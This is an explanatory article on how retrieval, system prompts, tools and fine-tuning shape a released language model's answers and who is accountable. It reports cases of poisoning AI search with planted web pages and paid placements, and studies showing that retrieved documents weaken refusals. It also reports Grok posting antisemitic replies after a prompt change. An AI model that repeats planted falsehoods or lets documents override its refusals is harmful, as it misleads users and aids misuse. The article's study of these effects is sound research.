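# How Retrieval, Tools and Fine-Tuning Change What a Released AI Model Produces, and Who Is Accountable

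## What can be changed after a model is released

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Most organisations that want a language model therefore adapt one that another company has trained. They write instructions for it, connect it to their documents and software, or train it further on their own data.

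An online shoe shop might use a technology company's model to run an assistant on its website that answers questions about sizes, deliveries and returns. Customers see one chat window with the shop's name on it, but several organisations have shaped the answers, some of them without changing the model itself.

### Tokens and weights

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token is typically a word, part of a word or a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as examples of common fragments that may each be a token. A model can handle rare or compound words by combining such fragments.

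The model itself is a neural network, made of many simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions, and no programmer writes in the answers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then on smaller, chosen examples, often with rewards for good answers (post-training). The result is a very large file of numbers. Here, "base weights" means that file as the developer released it, after post-training. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses "base model" only for the product of pre-training.

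### The model as a probability distribution

Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook illustrates this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most likely next token after the question is "Charles". The program adds "Charles" to the text and runs the network again, and now "Darwin" is the most likely.

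A short expression covers all of this:

p(y | c; W)

Here y is the output and W stands for the weights. The letter c stands for the context, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers: instructions, documents, tool results and the user's message. The expression as a whole is the probability of the output y, given the context c, for a model with weights W. For an answer of n tokens it is a product with one factor per token:

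p(y | c; W) = p(y₁ | c; W) × p(y₂ | c, y₁; W) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; W)

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with θ for the weights. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early difference affects what follows. If the assistant's answer about returns begins "You have 14", it will continue differently than if it begins "You have 30". Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and these steps are also tokens that affect the answer in the same way.

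Only the context c and the weights W determine the probabilities, so anyone who wants to change the probabilities must change the context or change the weights from W to W + Δ, where Δ is the set of numbers added to the weights.

Once the model has computed the probabilities, a program still has to pick a token. It could always pick the most probable one, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that few systems do this today. Most use other rules, many of which involve chance, so two customers who ask the same question can get different answers from the same c and W. Some products also run the finished text through a filter that blocks unwanted content. Sampling rules and filters change what the customer sees but not p(y | c; W).

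### Changing the context

In a modern product the user's message is often a small part of the context. Mei and colleagues describe c as something that software assembles afresh for each request, from up to six kinds of material. In the shoe shop's case these might be:

- standing instructions, called the system prompt ("You are the assistant of a shoe shop. Be brief.")
- passages from the shop's returns policy, which a search program has found for this question
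- descriptions of the tools that the model can ask to have run, such as a lookup in the order database
- notes saved from the customer's earlier chats
- the current state of affairs, for instance that the customer has logged in and has one open order
- the customer's question

The assembled text has a maximum length, so the software must also leave things out. In this arrangement, a product's "memory" of its customers consists of saved notes that the software copies back into c, rather than anything the model has learned from those customers.

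Context can have as strong an effect as retraining, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a mathematical reason. In the usual design of network, the transformer, each layer first gathers information from across the context into a list of numbers, a vector. It then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights; call this matrix W₁. Let a be the vector without the returns policy in the context and a′ the vector with it. Adding the policy changes the product from W₁a to W₁a′. Now leave the policy out and ask which change M to the weights would have produced the same result, so that (W₁ + M)a = W₁a′. The smallest such change is

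M = W₁(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a confirms the formula. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the product is W₁(a′ − a), and adding this to W₁a gives W₁a′. The formula needs a further term for a full stack of layers. For a single prediction, then, adding a document is equivalent to a small edit of the weights, and someone who sees only that prediction cannot tell which one happened.

The computer never actually makes the edit M, though, so the stored weights stay the same. M also depends on the token the network is processing, so another question would need a different M. A change Δ from real training is a single set of numbers that applies to every question from every customer until someone removes it.

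### What "fixed" means

Weights are fixed if a change to the product leaves every number in W the same. The product's answers can still change even when its weights are fixed.

By this test, prompts, retrieved documents and tools do not change any of the model's weights. If the shop replaces its returns policy on Monday night, the assistant can give a new answer on Tuesday with the same weights.

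Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it has two main forms. The first trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored in a separate file, while the base weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, which builds the adapter from two thin matrices per layer. When the assistant runs, the computer combines the base weights, W, with the adapter's changes, Δ, so the weights in effect are W + Δ. Removing the adapter restores the original model. In the second form, full fine-tuning, the training algorithm may adjust any of the model's weights. Whoever does this works on a copy and saves the altered model, W′ = W + Δ, in a separate file, so the developer's released file doesn't change.

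The statement "the developer's model has not changed" can therefore be true of all these products, even one whose answers no longer resemble the original model's. It is more useful to ask which weights the product runs on.

The same model name can refer to different weights. Michaelov and colleagues note that a known version which someone has downloaded is fixed by definition, whereas a company that hosts a model on its own computers can replace it. When they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default version could change with each release. Even a downloaded model can differ slightly from W, because operators often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory. This process, called quantisation, strictly speaking alters the model.

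In some research designs, answering a question does change the weights. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a small block of "fast" weights inside selected layers changes as the model processes its input. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with one training step after every 128 tokens of text and the rest of the model frozen. In these systems, a document becomes part of c and also changes some of the weights in the running copy, whereas ordinarily the weights stay fixed.

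### Who chooses each part

Four roles matter for the shoe shop's assistant. The developer is the technology company that trained and released the base model. The deployer is the shop, which uses the model in a service. The user is the customer who types a question. If the shop also pays a software firm to fine-tune the model on old chats between customers and staff, that firm is a modifier, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model that someone else developed. If the shop did the fine-tuning itself, it would be both deployer and modifier.

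| Part of the assistant | Where it enters | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | W | Developer |
| Fine-tuning data, and so the change to the weights | Δ | Modifier |
| System prompt | c | Deployer, sometimes beneath instructions from the developer |
| Returns policy and product pages | c | Deployer; a search program picks the passages |
| Tools and their results | c | Deployer picks the tools; an outside service may supply the results |
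| Question and earlier messages | c | User |
| Sampling rule and filters | After the probabilities | Whoever runs the model, or the deployer where the service allows it |

Real chains can be longer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer service chatbot much like this one, but with a separate company hosting the model. Firms can also share the work of fine-tuning. On the commercial platforms that *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses, the developer provides the model and the computers for the extra training, while the downstream firm contributes the data and its knowledge of the field.

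The roles are more settled than their names, which causes confusion. OpenAI ranks "developer" messages below its own and above the user's, and *Position is Power* (2025) makes clear that this "developer" is the deployer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call anyone who modifies another's model a downstream developer. They count both fine-tuning and "scaffolding", the software built around a model, as modification. Here, a modifier is someone who has altered the model itself, so a company that only writes a system prompt is just a deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reserve "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, and their "user" may be a bank that runs it in its business. The EU's AI Act calls that bank the deployer and calls the developer the provider. Reed and colleagues also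 name a party that the other schemes tend to leave out, the recipient, who experiences what the system does without having had any part in it, such as someone whose house an assistant sends a parcel to by mistake.

Knowledge, like choice, is spread among developers, deployers and users. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their model's limits and typical failures but not how others will use it. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm may occur, often with less technical skill than the developer. Users know best what they want from the model but may be unaware of weaknesses that developers or deployers have already found. Neumann and Singh add that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages, so usually nobody can observe the whole system.

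### Three duties of accountability

Because choices and knowledge are scattered, it is hard to say who should answer for a bad result or what answering would involve. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes a widely used definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as the forum's ability to request information, discuss it with the actor, and impose sanctions. Openness alone does not meet either definition, because a developer could publish every model weight without having to answer to anyone. *LAAF* (2026) likewise states that accountability is not a synonym for transparency, explainability or responsibility.

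When several parties have built a product, it helps to split the obligation into three duties: to explain what happened, to correct it, and to compensate for the harm. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) uses a related division into responsibility, auditability and redressability. Redress can take several forms, and different parties may be able to provide them. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish halting a harm, repairing it so that the injured party is back where they were, paying for it, and preventing it beforehand. Halting a harm, repairing it and keeping it from happening again belong to the duty to correct, and payment belongs to the duty to compensate.

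Suppose the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a pair of boots, when the shop's limit is 30. She posts them back on day 45 and the shop refuses them.

To explain the error, someone has to find out what was in the context and which weights produced the answer. The shop can look up its system prompt and the passages the search program found. The software firm may be the only one that knows whether the old chats it trained on came from a year when the limit was 60 days. The developer can describe the base model but may never have seen the conversation.

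How a fault can be corrected depends on where it is. The shop can replace an outdated document in minutes. If the fault is in the fine-tuning, the software firm has to retrain the adapter or the shop has to run the assistant without it. The developer can fix a fault in the base weights in a new version, but this helps only once the shop adopts it. Until then, the shop can add an instruction to the prompt or switch the assistant off. To put things right for this customer, the shop would take back the boots and refund her.

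Compensation covers the loss that remains, such as the postage the customer paid, and the party who pays need not be the one who made the mistake or the one able to fix it. Legal liability, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats as a part of accountability, bears most directly on the duty to compensate. Hopkins and colleagues argue that any form of redress must be technically and legally possible, and that the parties whose help it needs must either agree to it or be compelled to help. Agreement is hard to get when the shop can blame the model and the developer can blame how the shop set it up. The customer, who knows only the shop's name, may be passed from one support desk to the next.

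## How retrieved documents change an answer

The shoe shop's returns policy reaches the model in the context, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, a search program finds the best matches in a collection of documents and adds them to the context.

### From question to answer

Before a customer asks anything, a program splits the documents into passages, often paragraphs, because whole manuals would fill the context with irrelevant text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, split the English Wikipedia into paragraphs and got 20,464,398 passages. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception, so a search may find the paragraph with the refund limit and miss the one that excludes sale items.

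When a question arrives, the search program scores the passages against it. An and colleagues used BM25, a long-established formula that gives a passage points for containing the question's words. For a passage of average length, with the usual settings, it is

score = Σ r(w) × 2.2 f(w) / (f(w) + 1.2)

The sum runs over the words w in the question. f(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and r(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, so "refund" counts for more than "the". A word that occurs once adds r(w) to the score, and a word that occurs twice adds 1.375 × r(w). No word can add more than 2.2 × r(w), however often it occurs. The full formula also lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain the question's words by chance.

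Many systems instead use a neural network for this step. The network turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the program ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. This "dense" retrieval can match "money back" with "refund" even though they share no words.

The program keeps the k passages with the highest scores. An and colleagues set k to five. A template then joins the instruction i, the passages D and the question q into one text, so the probability of an answer y becomes

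p(y | i ⊕ D ⊕ q; W)

where ⊕ stands for joining texts and W for the weights, as before. The model receives the passages as ordinary tokens, in the same stream as the instruction and the question.

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I get a refund on my boots after 45 days?" Leave out the common words, and let the weights be 4 for "refund", 3 for "days" and 2 for "boots". The shop's collection holds three passages of about average length:

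| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Refund policy: we refund unworn boots and shoes within 60 days of delivery. | 4 × 1.375 + 3 + 2 = 10.5 |
| If your parcel is more than five days late, we refund the delivery charge. | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Clean leather boots weekly. New boots need about ten days to soften fully. | 2 × 1.375 + 3 = 5.75 |

With k = 2, the refund policy and the passage on late parcels go into the context, and the likely answer is yes. But the shop cut its limit to 30 days last spring and nobody updated the policy page. An employee now replaces "60" with "30". The page still scores 10.5, because neither number occurs in the question, and the search returns the same two pages. The likely answer is now no, although only one number in D has changed and the weights, the instruction and the question are the same.

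BM25 measures overlap in wording, not whether a page is current. If the employee uploads the new policy but forgets to delete the old one, both pages score 10.5 and take both places, so the model receives two contradictory limits. The customer's answer could then depend on which of the tied pages the program puts last. *MillStone* (2025) summarises experiments by Su and colleagues on 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which larger models favoured the evidence that came later.

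### Documents that contradict what the model learned

The model is unlikely to have learned the shop's refund limit, so a document stating it seldom contradicts anything in the weights. Other documents contradict facts that the model has learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Early experiments on these conflicts gave very different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues instead used fluently written false passages, and models gave the false answer about 96% of the time.

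Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the documents. If someone swaps only the director's name in a passage about a film, the rest of the passage still fits the real director, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch around the false name doesn't have this mismatch.

Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came after a single false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

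In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the false sentence was added as a new source. Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models switched less often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly Wikipedia views, and each 2.7-fold increase in views cut the odds of a switch by 31–40%, depending on the model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick switched on 84.6% of the most obscure third of the questions and 53.8% of the most famous third.

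The wording of the task had the largest effect. When instructed to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence nearly every time. Even when instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A deployer can therefore change how much a model relies on a document with a one-line instruction, but the instruction to use its own knowledge fails more than half the time on some models.

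These tests used short questions and a single sentence with no author, date or source. They show that one such sentence can displace a learned fact, though a long web page with visible signs of unreliability might have less effect. Irrelevant text can also displace learned facts. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models abandoned what they had learned in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage preceded the question.

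Researchers disagree about which of a model's learned facts are hardest to override with retrieved documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents had the least influence on facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predicted a document's influence better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata counted how often editors had revised the Wikidata entry behind each question and found no such effect, but thinks this is probably because facts about films and books hardly change, so the edit counts reflect editors' habits. If changing facts are harder to override, RAG is less effective at its main use, which is supplying facts that have changed.

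The shop's own policy is an easier case. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), earlier work shows that large models follow coherent documents even when the documents contradict the models' own knowledge, and do so more when that knowledge is weak. The assistant will probably repeat whatever is on the refund page, even if it is wrong.

### When outsiders write the documents

The shop chooses the pages in its own collection, but a chatbot that searches the open web takes its passages from pages that anyone could have published.

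As a test, in February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It put Germain first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude did not, according to a reprint of Germain's article in the Namibian Sun (2026). Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and those doubts then seemed to fade for a while. A second page, about invented traffic officers with a talent for hula-hooping, had the same effect. Scientific American's interviewer searched for the subject during the recording and got an AI summary that named the officers.

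Germain had made the contest up, so the answers must have come from that page or from later copies of it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same trick with a rival ranking, but the chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because a BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his original claim, even though the BBC article presented it as false. If he is right, the article debunking the claim also made it more prominent in search results.

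Gizmodo reported that Google's summary later stopped naming Germain and that ChatGPT seems to have dropped the claim too. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam rules also cover AI answers in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026), and its policy page now counts attempts to manipulate those answers as spam. A search company can enforce such a rule without retraining a model, because a page that the search no longer returns doesn't enter the model's context.

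Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied the same effect in a controlled experiment. They describe AI search as a longer version of the pipeline above, in which the system rewrites the user's question into search terms, collects candidate pages, re-scores them for relevance and credibility, and writes an answer with citations. In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles through ordinary accounts on nine public platforms. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. Each contained distinctive phrases or figures that had not appeared in any earlier answer. The researchers then questioned ten AI search services for a week.

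Eight of the ten cited an article about the invented concept. Once a service had cited an article on a subject for the first time, its answers on that subject looked like this on average:

| Subject of the articles | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

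These rates leave out the days before the first citation and the services that never cited an article. Across all services and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted phrase. A citation often had no visible effect on the text. After the first citation, Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37.1% of its answers, but none of those answers contained a planted phrase.

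An outsider's page therefore has the most influence when little else exists on the subject, as with Germain's page about hot dogs and journalists. Liu and colleagues found that articles on sites the services already cited often appeared sooner than matching articles elsewhere, and that a self-hosted blog with 40 posts was still uncited after a week. Germain, however, succeeded with a personal website, perhaps because an established journalist's site ranks higher in search results than a new blog. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

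Publishing on the favoured sites is fairly easy. Of 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Some firms also sell placement. For $14, one vendor placed articles about an invented research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes, and an AI search service cited one of the articles within the hour. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such placements succeed.

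Some outsiders have more harmful aims than a journalist running a test. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a study by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that included one and warned against it in 9%. Outsiders also target politics. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false information to AI systems. False posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

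If a chatbot sends a shoe shop's customers to an imitation of the shop's website, the shop cannot solve the problem by editing its own documents, because it did not deploy the chatbot.

### What retrieval does to refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly with questions that come without documents. An and colleagues tested whether models still refuse when retrieval adds documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models under three conditions: without documents, with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and with the same paragraphs and permission to use the model's own knowledge as well. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe systems several generations old.

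Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers fell into seven of the study's 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them. Letting the models use their own knowledge made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe answers hardly changed and stayed very low in every setting.

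The obvious suspect is harmful material in Wikipedia itself. An and colleagues had two automated judges check the paragraphs, and only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of questions with such a set and to 7.9% of questions with a safe set. Together these make up the overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

A harmful document made an unsafe answer four times as likely, but safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for 81.8% of the unsafe answers. If the shop's software firm removed every harmful paragraph from such a collection, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

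An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a passage about why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and wrote a misleading speech in favour of denial. In others, the model was told to use only the documents but added harmful details from its own knowledge, which it had not given when there were no documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources is too unlike the examples in safety training to trigger a refusal. A single paragraph was enough to change the model's behaviour, and more paragraphs increased the effect.

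A model can also look safe because it is bad at the task. Google's Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions and passages containing the answers, it got only 42.5% right and declined to answer 22.2%. It often misclassified the passages as irrelevant.

Tests of the model alone can also overstate how easily an attack will work once retrieval is added. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find strings of text that, when added to a question, get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Most strings that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents failed when the model was also given retrieved documents. Strings tuned with documents present did better, but they lost part of their effect because adding a string to the question also changes which passages the search finds.

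Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, took the search step out of the experiment and chose the documents themselves. They wanted to separate the effect of a harmful answer in the documents from the effect of the subject or the extra text. Their analysis used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia. Five models, all with weights that anyone can download, answered each question under four conditions:

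- with no documents
- with documents that included the answer
- with documents on the same subject but without the answer
- with random harmless documents

On harmless questions from another test, supplying the answer raised accuracy from between 3.6% and 9.6% to between 82.4% and 91.9%, so all five models could use documents well. For the harmful questions, the percentage of correct answers was:

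| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A correct answer to a harmful question can be harmless, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three automated judges rate harmfulness separately. The harmfulness rates were lower than the accuracy figures, but they also peaked for every model when the documents included the answer. When the documents covered the same subject without the answer, only Qwen became clearly more harmful than it was without documents. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low, and the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed roughly the same or fell. All five models gave their safest results with random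 documents.

The safety that random documents bring is partly superficial. Many of the refusals with random documents cited missing information. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question as inappropriate and suggested where to seek help. With random documents, it replied that the passages were about gardening and did not cover the subject. Both answers are safe, but a model that declines only because the relevant passage is missing may comply when someone adds it.

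Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that when the documents included the answers, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. They had expected the models that were best at using documents to be the least safe. They tested only five models, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance. All five are small, and the researchers left out commercial models because the test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

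### Presence or content

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, argue that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safety, largely regardless of what the text contains. They tested models on their own and as agents that could choose whether to search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B refused 86% on its own and 57% as a Wikipedia agent. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 90% and 62%. Adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts restored some refusals but usually not all. Web access did not significantly affect safety on harmless prompts.

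To find out why retrieval made an agent built on LLaMA3.2-3B less safe, Yu and colleagues varied its search. One retrieved document was enough to produce most of the drop in safety. Searching in four rounds, with ten documents each time, lowered safety only slightly further. They then improved the search, so that the share of relevant documents it found in its top five results rose from 16.8% to 49.7%. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it was slightly better. They concluded that neither the amount nor the accuracy of the retrieved text was the main cause.

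The results for random documents in RAG-Safety-Bench are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If any retrieved text weakened refusals, random text should have done so too, but it produced the safest behaviour. Content clearly matters, because harmful answers rose most when the documents included the answer, and An and colleagues found a fourfold difference between harmful and safe document sets.

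Yu and colleagues compared more documents with fewer and better searches with worse ones, but their agents always searched for text related to the request, so content did not vary in the same way. They also measured the improvement in accuracy on a fact-checking dataset, not on the harmful requests. Turning a model into an agent changes its instructions as well as its documents. Yu and colleagues suggest that prompts to "retrieve and answer" may override safety instructions, or that the model treats the task as summarising rather than as deciding whether to help. Either could reduce refusals even if the documents themselves had no effect. Testing agents with the same instructions but no documents, and then with random ones, would help to separate these explanations.

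The random condition in RAG-Safety-Bench is also an imperfect test, because many of the refusals came from a lack of information. It still shows that extra text alone did not make these five models less safe.

The evidence is least settled for relevant documents that don't contain the answer. An and colleagues found a large effect from documents they classed as safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect only in Qwen. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of choosing documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the article that contained the answer. An and colleagues relied on automated judges, which may have classed as safe some encyclopaedic text that helped with a harmful request. Some of their "safe" sets may therefore have been closer to sets that included the answer.

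Relevant documents can lead a model to produce harmful material that the documents don't contain. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. When given documents on the subject, it noted that they lacked the information but then supplied harmful instructions. With random documents, it noted the gap and stopped. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) likewise attributes the harmful content in its web search experiments to the model rather than the page. It also cites work in which retrieved text made models refuse too much.

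On the evidence so far, the effect depends on the model, the relevance of the documents and the instructions around them. A developer's safety results for the model alone cannot show how the shop's assistant will behave with documents, so the shop, or whoever builds the assistant, has to test the combination.

### How reliable the automated judges are

All these safety figures depend on programs that label answers, because nobody can read tens of thousands of them by hand. Researchers often report how well two judges agree as Cohen's kappa:

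κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most answers are safe, so two judges that flag few answers will often agree by accident.

RAG-Safety-Bench used Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as judges, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, but the two pairs that included ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48. Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all answers and ShieldGemma 16.9%, so they would agree on about 74% of answers by chance. With a kappa of 0.47 or 0.48, they agreed on roughly 86% and disagreed on about one answer in seven, which is nearly as many as either judge flagged.

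The difference between the judges also depends on the subject. For questions about assault, Llama Guard flagged 8.2% of answers and ShieldGemma 26.0%. For fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser still found that the broad trends were generally the same with each judge.

Automated judges agreed better with people in the checks that researchers ran. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 50 items per category and reported kappas of 0.75 for harmfulness and 0.79 for refusals. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether answers were correct, and its grades matched those of human readers in 95–96% of 100 examples. Agreement was lower, at 85%, for sorting refusals by reason.

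A judge can also be wrong more often under one condition than another. A short refusal is easy to recognise as safe. With documents, models write longer answers full of facts about dangerous subjects, and a judge may flag a harmless summary or miss a harmful detail. Checking by hand, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found some harmful answers that the judges had missed, mostly descriptions of historical events and non-violent crimes that probably should have been flagged. Such errors could make the jump from 0.3% to 9.2% in An and colleagues' results look larger or smaller than it was. The increase itself is more certain than its size, since several teams found increases with different judges.

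*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines another weakness of judges that compare an answer with a reference. The judge is itself a language model, and it can grade wrongly when the reference contradicts what it learned in training. A shop that uses such a judge to check its assistant against the new 30-day limit is unlikely to have this problem, because the judge has probably never learned the shop's policy. The choice of safety judge could matter more, because a shop that relied on ShieldGemma alone to check whether its assistant helps people commit refund fraud might see almost no warnings.

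## How instructions and tools change what a model does

Besides documents, a deployer adds instructions and tools to the context. The instructions shape how the assistant answers, and the tools let it act, for instance by refunding a customer.

### The system prompt

The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which customers don't usually see. The shoe shop's might read: "You are the assistant of a shoe shop. Be brief. Look up the order before you discuss a refund. We refund unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery."

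These sentences tend to outweigh a customer's message because developers train their models to give priority to text marked as the system prompt. Even so, an instruction only changes how likely each response is. "Be brief" makes short answers more likely, but the model will still give a long one now and then. The shop can rewrite the prompt in a minute, and the new wording, including any mistake in it, then applies to every conversation.

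In July 2025, a few lines of instructions drastically changed what Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X. Users could summon Grok by tagging it in a post. On 8 July it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). In an explanation that the website *groks instructies* reproduces in full, xAI later blamed a change to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

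By xAI's account, the change went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and added an outdated set of instructions to Grok's context. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the change. To find the cause, they ran ablations, removing parts of the system and observing what changed. They traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to continue in the spirit of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

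xAI added that no other service running on a Grok model was affected. This supports its explanation, because those services used xAI's models without the extra lines. But "independent of the language model" is only accurate about what changed on 7 July. The replies depended on the weights as well as the context, and a model with different weights might have received the same lines and still refused to praise Hitler. The explanation also fits some replies better than others. Engadget notes that Nazi references sometimes appeared without any prompting from users, which an instruction to mirror the user's tone doesn't explain, although the pressure to be engaging might.

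Grok had also produced Holocaust denial in May 2025, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification". xAI then promised checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) reproduces a July letter in which US lawmakers reminded the company of this promise. The July instructions came in through other code, so a review of the main prompt alone might not have caught them.

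xAI was both developer and deployer, so its staff could inspect the code and the prompt and rerun the model within hours. If the shoe shop's assistant went wrong in this way, the shop could check its own prompt but might not know whether the company hosting the model had added instructions above it.

### The tool loop

A language model only produces text. It can trigger an action when the software around it treats some of that text as a request to run a program. Developers' manuals, such as OpenAI's *function calling*, describe much the same sequence:

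1. The deployer's software sends the model the context, including a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a format for its inputs.
2. The model generates either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. The software runs the program.
4. The software adds the result to the context and sends it back to the model.
5. The model continues, with an answer or another request.

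Anthropic describes the cycle this way: "the model asks, you execute, you report back, the model continues." Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* explains that a web search, for example, can instead run on Anthropic's computers, and the deployer only has to switch it on.

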